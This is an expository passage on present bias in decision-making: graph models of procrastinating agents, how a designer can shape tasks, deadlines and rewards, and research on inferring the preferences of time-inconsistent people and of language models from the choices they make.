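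If only collected rewards count towards the budget, deciding whether a designer can get the agent to finish is NP-complete even for a budget of zero. Approximating the smallest budget within a fixed factor is also NP-hard. Any multiple of zero is zero, so an approximation algorithm would still have to determine whether a budget of zero is enough.

Rewards also can't always replace a deadline. In another version of the story, the car gets dirtier each day, so washing it on day i costs i/50. Alice would receive 1 euro for the job, but she puts it off every day and gives up on day 50. A deadline on day 16 solves the problem, because washing the car that day costs 0.32 and the reward feels like 0.33. If she had 100 days and no earlier deadline, she would wait until the last day however large the reward, and her parents would have to offer 6 euros to get the car washed.

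### Guiding the agent through required tasks

A designer may care how the agent finishes as well as whether it does. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?*, give the example of a doctoral student with three possible sequences of projects. She has β = 1/3 and a reward of 24, so she continues while the perceived cost is at most 8.

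| Route | Costs of the projects | As seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |
| B | 6, 1, 6 | 8⅓ |
| C | 6, 1, 3, 7 | 9⅔ |

Left alone, she starts out planning to take route A, switches to B after the first project and to C after the second. Her supervisor most wants her to do the last project on route B. If that is the only route left, she never starts, because 8⅓ is more than 8. The supervisor should instead delete only the project of cost 3. She then sets out for A, switches to B and completes it. Route A gets her to start, as the concert career did for the violinist.

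Deletions are sometimes not enough. In an example from the 2026 paper by Belova and colleagues, an engineer has β = 1/2 and a reward of 36, so he accepts a perceived cost of at most 18. A thorough route has three steps costing 10 each and includes an evaluation that his team lead considers essential. Its perceived cost from the start is 20, so he won't choose it. The team lead removes a tempting shortcut and adds a link of cost 1 from a simpler route to the thorough one. The engineer begins the simpler route, whose steps cost 10, 8 and 8, because its perceived cost is 18. After one step, the perceived cost is 8 + 4 = 12 for finishing that route and 1 + 10 = 11 for crossing over, so he crosses over and does the evaluation.

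Finding such changes is hard in general, even with a single required task. A designer who may delete k edges can try every set of k, but a graph with 1,000 edges has about 166 million sets of three and more than 10¹⁵ sets of six. Belova and colleagues gave strong evidence that no algorithm avoids this kind of growth in every graph. The two papers then examined which restrictions on the task make the problem manageable.

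| Restriction | Result | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Few deletions and only short paths | tractable | 2024 |
| Few edges beyond those of a tree | tractable | 2024 |
| Tree-like graph with few distinct path costs | tractable | 2026 |
| A fixed number of nodes that together touch every edge | tractable, but time grows steeply with that number | 2026 |
| Paths of at most 8 edges, any number of deletions | NP-hard | 2024 |
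| Every edge but one costs 1 | NP-hard | 2024 |
| Tree-like graph with arbitrary costs | NP-hard | 2026 |

"Tree-like" here means having low treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1 and gives the agent only one path to t, so there is nothing to change. The problem is already NP-hard at treewidth 2. The main 2026 algorithm goes through the possible remaining costs from each node to t after the changes, so it is fast only when these costs can take few different values.

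The 2026 hardness proof again depends on a route whose edge weights must add up to an exact total. The designer has to choose one edge from each of several groups so that a tempting detour has that total. If the total is too high, the agent never sets out in the right direction, and if it is too low, the agent takes the detour and misses the required task. Belova and colleagues argue that real workflows tend to be short and layered, which would put many of them among the easier cases.

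### One task for many different agents

All these methods assume that the designer knows β. But a course or a savings scheme has to serve many people, each with a different β. Kleinberg and Oren therefore asked how many different paths agents can take through the same graph as β varies from 0 to 1.

The number of paths is at most the number of edges, and so at most of order n², because agents choose each edge over a single interval of β. An edge of cost c from the agent's node to a node w has perceived cost c + β·d(w), where d(w) is the cost of the cheapest path from w to t. This is a straight line in β, and the agent takes the edge whose line is lowest. A line that is lowest at two values of β is lowest everywhere between them.

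Whenever the path changes as β rises from 0 to 1, the old and new paths agree up to some node and then take different edges. The old edge's interval has ended, so each change rules out an edge for every agent with a higher β. A graph with 20 nodes can have 262,144 routes from s to t but at most 190 edges, so agents use at most 190 of the routes. Kleinberg and Oren also found graphs in which the number of paths agents take grows in proportion to n², so the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

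In the earlier graph where the agent takes a path of cost 26 instead of 20, the agent at s compares a perceived cost of 16 + 4β through a with 8 + 16β through c. These are equal at β = 2/3. Agents with β above 2/3 go through a, at a total cost of 20. Agents with β below 2/3 go to c, where they choose e over d because any agent with β below 3/4 does, and their total cost is 26. No agent takes the third route, so the path shows an observer only whether the agent's β is above or below 2/3.

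Kleinberg and Oren left open how to find the best subgraph for a mixed population, but they solved a simpler problem. Suppose a designer can split one task of total cost c into k steps, with a reward r at the end. If β is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest share of agents that can finish is

(1 − c/r)^(1/k).

The formula follows from the gap between the reward and the remaining cost. This gap is r − c at the start and grows to r by the end. An agent takes a step only if its β is at least

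1 − (gap before the step)/(gap after it).

However the designer divides the task, the ratios of successive gaps multiply to (r − c)/r. The designer therefore minimizes the highest threshold by making all k ratios equal to (1 − c/r)^(1/k). For a task of cost 75 and a reward of 100, the best divisions are as follows.

| Steps | Costs of the steps | Lowest β that finishes | Share that finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
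| 1 | 75 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 2 | 25, 50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 10.4, 14.6, 20.7, 29.3 | 0.29 | 71% |

The steps should start small and grow, because an agent deciding on an early step also counts the work still to come. With two equal steps of 37.5, only 40% of agents would finish, since the first step would require a β of at least 0.6. With steps of 15 and 60, 40% would also finish, but another 22.5% would do the first step and then quit. With the best division, every step requires the same minimum β, so anyone who starts also finishes.

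The percentages depend on β being evenly spread across agents. The best division is the same for any mix of agents, because it sets the lowest possible threshold for finishing.

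## Inferring what an inconsistent person wants

A designer who knows what each step costs an agent can predict its path. Observers often face the reverse problem of inferring what a person values from the path they take. Present bias makes this harder because people may not choose what is best by their own standards.

In the earlier graph with three routes, an agent with β = 1/2 goes through c and e at a total cost of 26, although 20 was possible. Suppose an observer sees this path and knows every cost except that of the last edge, from e to t. If the observer assumes the agent is consistent, they will infer that the route costs at most 20. Its first two edges cost 8 and 2, so they will estimate the last at no more than 10, when it actually costs 16. An assistant relying on this estimate would rank the route among the cheapest and recommend it next time.

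Allowing for present bias removes the error. The agent's choice at c shows only that the last edge costs at most 8 + 6/β. If β is above 2/3, the choice at s gives a tighter limit of 2 + 8/β.

| β | Highest possible cost of the last edge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 32 |

The true cost of 16 is now possible, but so is a cost of 12 with a mild bias or 30 with a strong one. The path sets no lower limit. To narrow the range, the observer needs more observations or a prior idea of which values are plausible.

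### Building the bias into the observer's model

Inferring what people want from their actions is called inverse planning, or inverse reinforcement learning. The usual method assumes that people choose the best action apart from random errors. Random errors average out over many observations, but a bias doesn't, because it pushes choices in the same direction every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

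Their paper neither uses nor cites the graph model. It draws on the same economics, including O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive and sophisticated agents, but uses hyperbolic discounting in place of β. An outcome at delay d has weight 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means a stronger bias. With k = 1, a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. The preference reverses once the $100 is less than nine days away, whereas under β alone it would reverse only on the day the $100 is available.

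The agents also make random errors. They choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(α × value), which is called softmax noise. If one of two actions has a value 1 higher than the other, the agent picks it 73% of the time when α = 1 and 99% when α = 5. An action's value is the sum of the discounted utilities that the agent expects to follow from it. A naive agent wrongly assumes that its later choices will use today's discounting.

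Evans and colleagues have agents walk through a small street grid to a restaurant. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another one step later, so a doughnut can be tempting now and regrettable afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that k = 1, a doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, and a vegetarian café gives 2 and then 9. One doughnut store is 4 steps from the start. The shortest route to the café takes 7 steps and passes a second, identical store after 5.

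| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with the nearer store 4 steps away | 10/5 − 6/6 = 1 | 2/8 + 9/9 = 1.25 |
| One step from the second store | 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 | 2/4 + 9/5 = 2.3 |

A naive walker sets out for the café and ends up in the second doughnut store. A sophisticated walker foresees this. If a detour of 9 steps avoids the store, its value at the start is 2/10 + 9/11 = 1.02, slightly more than the nearer doughnut's value, so the sophisticated walker takes the detour. A consistent walker who makes no random errors would do neither.

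The observer's model runs this reasoning backwards. It starts with a prior probability for each combination of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of agent, then reweights each combination in proportion to how well it predicts the observed walk. The result is a joint posterior, which captures how the explanations depend on one another.

For the walk that ends in the second store, the model implies that the walker is either naive or very noisy. If the walker is naive, the café must be worth more than a doughnut, but not by enough for the walker to resist the doughnut. In the numerical example, the café's later benefit must lie between 6.75 and 12.5.

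The model also allows for false beliefs. A person on the long route may be avoiding doughnuts, or may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing it has closed.

### What human judges made of the same walks

Evans and colleagues compared their model with people's judgments in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, then saw one of the two walks and rated four explanations for it. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the walk that ended in the doughnut store, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour.

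In the second experiment, people had no such history and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the first walk and 40 for the second. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. The model ranks time inconsistency lower because an inconsistent agent takes these walks only if its utilities fall within a narrow range.

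In the third experiment, 50 participants saw three walks by the same person, who went to a doughnut store twice and took the long detour to the café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, and 54% of participants agreed. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the detour only as an error.

This agreement is weaker than the two percentages suggest, partly because one is a degree of belief and the other is a share of people. If every participant had been 59% confident in the café, all of them would have chosen it. The share of people is also within the paper's margin of 7 percentage points of an even split, and the usual 95% margin for 50 single answers would be about 14 points.

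Agreement with human judges cannot establish the true preference either, since people may share the same mistaken assumptions. The walker was fictional, so there was no true preference to check against. Evans and colleagues described finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

### Ten days to do the work

Evans and Stuhlmüller also wrote an online book with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute announced as a guide to richer models of human planning. In one example, a person with a ten-day deadline leaves a task until the last opportunity. The work costs 1, and each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the reward. An observer who doesn't know the reward considers values from 0.5 to 8.

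If the reward is 4, a consistent person works at once and gains 3. A naive person with k = 2 values working today at −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 and working tomorrow at −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, and so waits. The person makes the same choice every day until the last opportunity. By then the reward has fallen to 3.2 and working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, which is slightly better than not working, so the person does the work.

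The book compares two models of the observer. In the first, the observer assumes that the person plans optimally apart from random errors. In the second, the observer also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting. With two days left, the first observer is almost certain that the reward is too small to justify the work, and puts the probability that the person will do it at the last minute at 0.005. The second puts it at about 0.2, and no higher because the person may be consistent and uninterested, or so biased that they won't do the work even at the deadline.

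When the person then does the work, the first model's estimates change drastically, now implying that the reward is large after all and that the person chooses almost at random. In the second model, the estimated reward rises and the estimated noise barely changes. The exact probabilities depend on the priors and on the book's made-up sequence of choices, so they don't show how often real procrastinators finish.

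The task has the same shape as the chain that Kleinberg and Oren used to show exponential loss, except that each delay has the same cost, 0.1, as in the parcel story. They used the chain to study how much loss a known bias can cause, while the book uses it to examine what a series of delays reveals when both the bias and the reward are unknown.

### Different wishes behind the same choices

More data won't always settle what a person wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. These steps are worth −1, −16 and 30, and with k = 1, a value t steps away is divided by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth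 −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

A different set of values produces exactly the same behaviour.

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | buy and exercise, for 13 |
| Likes having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | buy and go home, for 1 |

In both cases buying seems worth 1 at the start and exercising seems worth −1 at the gym, while going home is worth 0. Softmax choices depend only on the differences between these values, so even the rate of errors is the same. An observer who watched one of these people a million times and knew k exactly couldn't tell which of the two it was. Yet only one of them would benefit from a push to exercise.

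Skalse and Abate proved that this problem arises in nearly every task that must end within a fixed number of steps. Whatever the rewards in such a task, another set of rewards produces the same observed behaviour but a different best plan for a consistent agent. The proof assumes that the consistent agent discounts the first step of delay differently from the observed agent. They also proved that the problem arises in some tasks even when both agents discount that step equally.

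The theorems concern behaviour within one task, so changing the task can help show what a person wants. Suppose the gym asks members to make a binding choice, one step ahead, between exercising and going home. For the person who wants to be fit, exercising is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 at that point, so this person chooses to exercise. For the other person it is worth −1/2, so that person chooses to go home. Commitments can therefore reveal preferences as well as change behaviour.

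### When the observer has the wrong bias in mind

So far the observer has known roughly how the person plans. Without that knowledge, almost any goal can fit the behaviour. The person who skips the gym might want exercise above all else and reliably choose the worst way of getting it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because some absurd combinations of goals and planning methods are about as simple as the sensible ones.

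Evans and colleagues avoid the difficulty by considering only a few kinds of planner. That is a reasonable assumption about people, but it can't be inferred from the observed choices. It is also hard to list every bias in advance. As the Alignment Forum post *What are biases anyway* argues, the word "bias" covers very different types of mathematical objects.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) simulates a person torn between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. In this model, a fast, automatic system favours the doughnut and a slower, deliberate system favours the kale. Overruling the fast system carries a penalty, which is larger when the doughnut is near, so the simulated person walks around the doughnut when starting far away and eats it when starting close by.

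An observer that assumed a single rational planner concluded that the person wanted doughnuts, even with plenty of data and the correct discount rates. Peysakhovich then tried observers that modeled both systems. The model has a naive version, in which the fast system ignores the slow system's future influence, and a sophisticated version, in which it takes that influence into account. Each observer recovered the preferences when it assumed the right version. An observer that assumed the naive version misread a sophisticated agent's preferences, even though it accounted for the two systems, while one that assumed the sophisticated version still ranked a naive agent's preferences correctly.

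These conclusions also depend on a value judgment. Peysakhovich counts the slow system's preferences as the person's true ones. In a hyperbolic model, the observer must instead decide whether to favor the preferences the person has at the start or those they have when facing the doughnut.

One response is to learn the person's planning method from data. Rohin Shah and co-authors tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) by training a neural network to imitate the person's planning. The learned planner could do better than a wrong assumption about the bias, but the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

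If the observer does know the bias, the bias can even help with the inference, as Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan argued in *Irrationality can help reward inference* (2019). In the café example, a consistent walker who goes to the café reveals only that its later benefit is more than 2, while a naive walker who sets out for the café and gives in to a doughnut reveals that this benefit is between 6.75 and 12.5.

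An observer seldom knows the cause of real procrastination that well. A student who starts late may discount the future steeply, may never have settled on a time to begin, or may be waiting for a less busy day. People often leave tax returns and parking fines until close to the deadline, and all three explanations fit. A model that includes only discounting and random error has to attribute every delay to one of them or to a lack of interest.

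### Fitting preferences and planning flaws to language models

Researchers now apply joint inference to AI systems as well as people. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (October 2026) fitted preferences and planning flaws together to the choices of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The preferences were weights on the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. The flaws were discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action, imprecise choice and occasional random choice. The study modeled discounting as exponential, like δ, so it did not test for present bias.

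The language models played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they were given. In the first, they could pay into a fund that benefited both players. In the second, the two players had to contribute enough to avoid a possible loss. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Each game had 500 scenarios of one to five rounds. Abels and colleagues ran 100 of these ten times and the rest once, for a total of 1,400 episodes for each language model and set of instructions.

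The instructions described 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. The researchers could therefore compare their estimates with a target, which was not possible in the restaurant experiments. Across the preference weights, the correlation between target and estimate was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the shared-resource game. Fitting the flaws along with the preferences predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. A fit from one game also helped to some extent in predicting choices in the others.

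Abels and colleagues also gave the language models 15 preference tests, ten established and five new, in which the models chose between fixed options. Without a persona, all three models weighted their partner's earnings about as heavily as their own in these tests, but gave the partner's earnings almost no weight in the games. Predictions based on the tests underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves in every game.

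A persona is an imperfect standard because a language model may not follow its instructions. The persona that cared only about the environment had a target weight of 1, but the average estimate was 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public goods game and only 0.423 in the shared-resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the shared-resource game, or the fitted planner may have given a wrong estimate from their choices. Restraint in that game can both protect the resource and raise the player's own earnings, which makes the two motives harder to tell apart.
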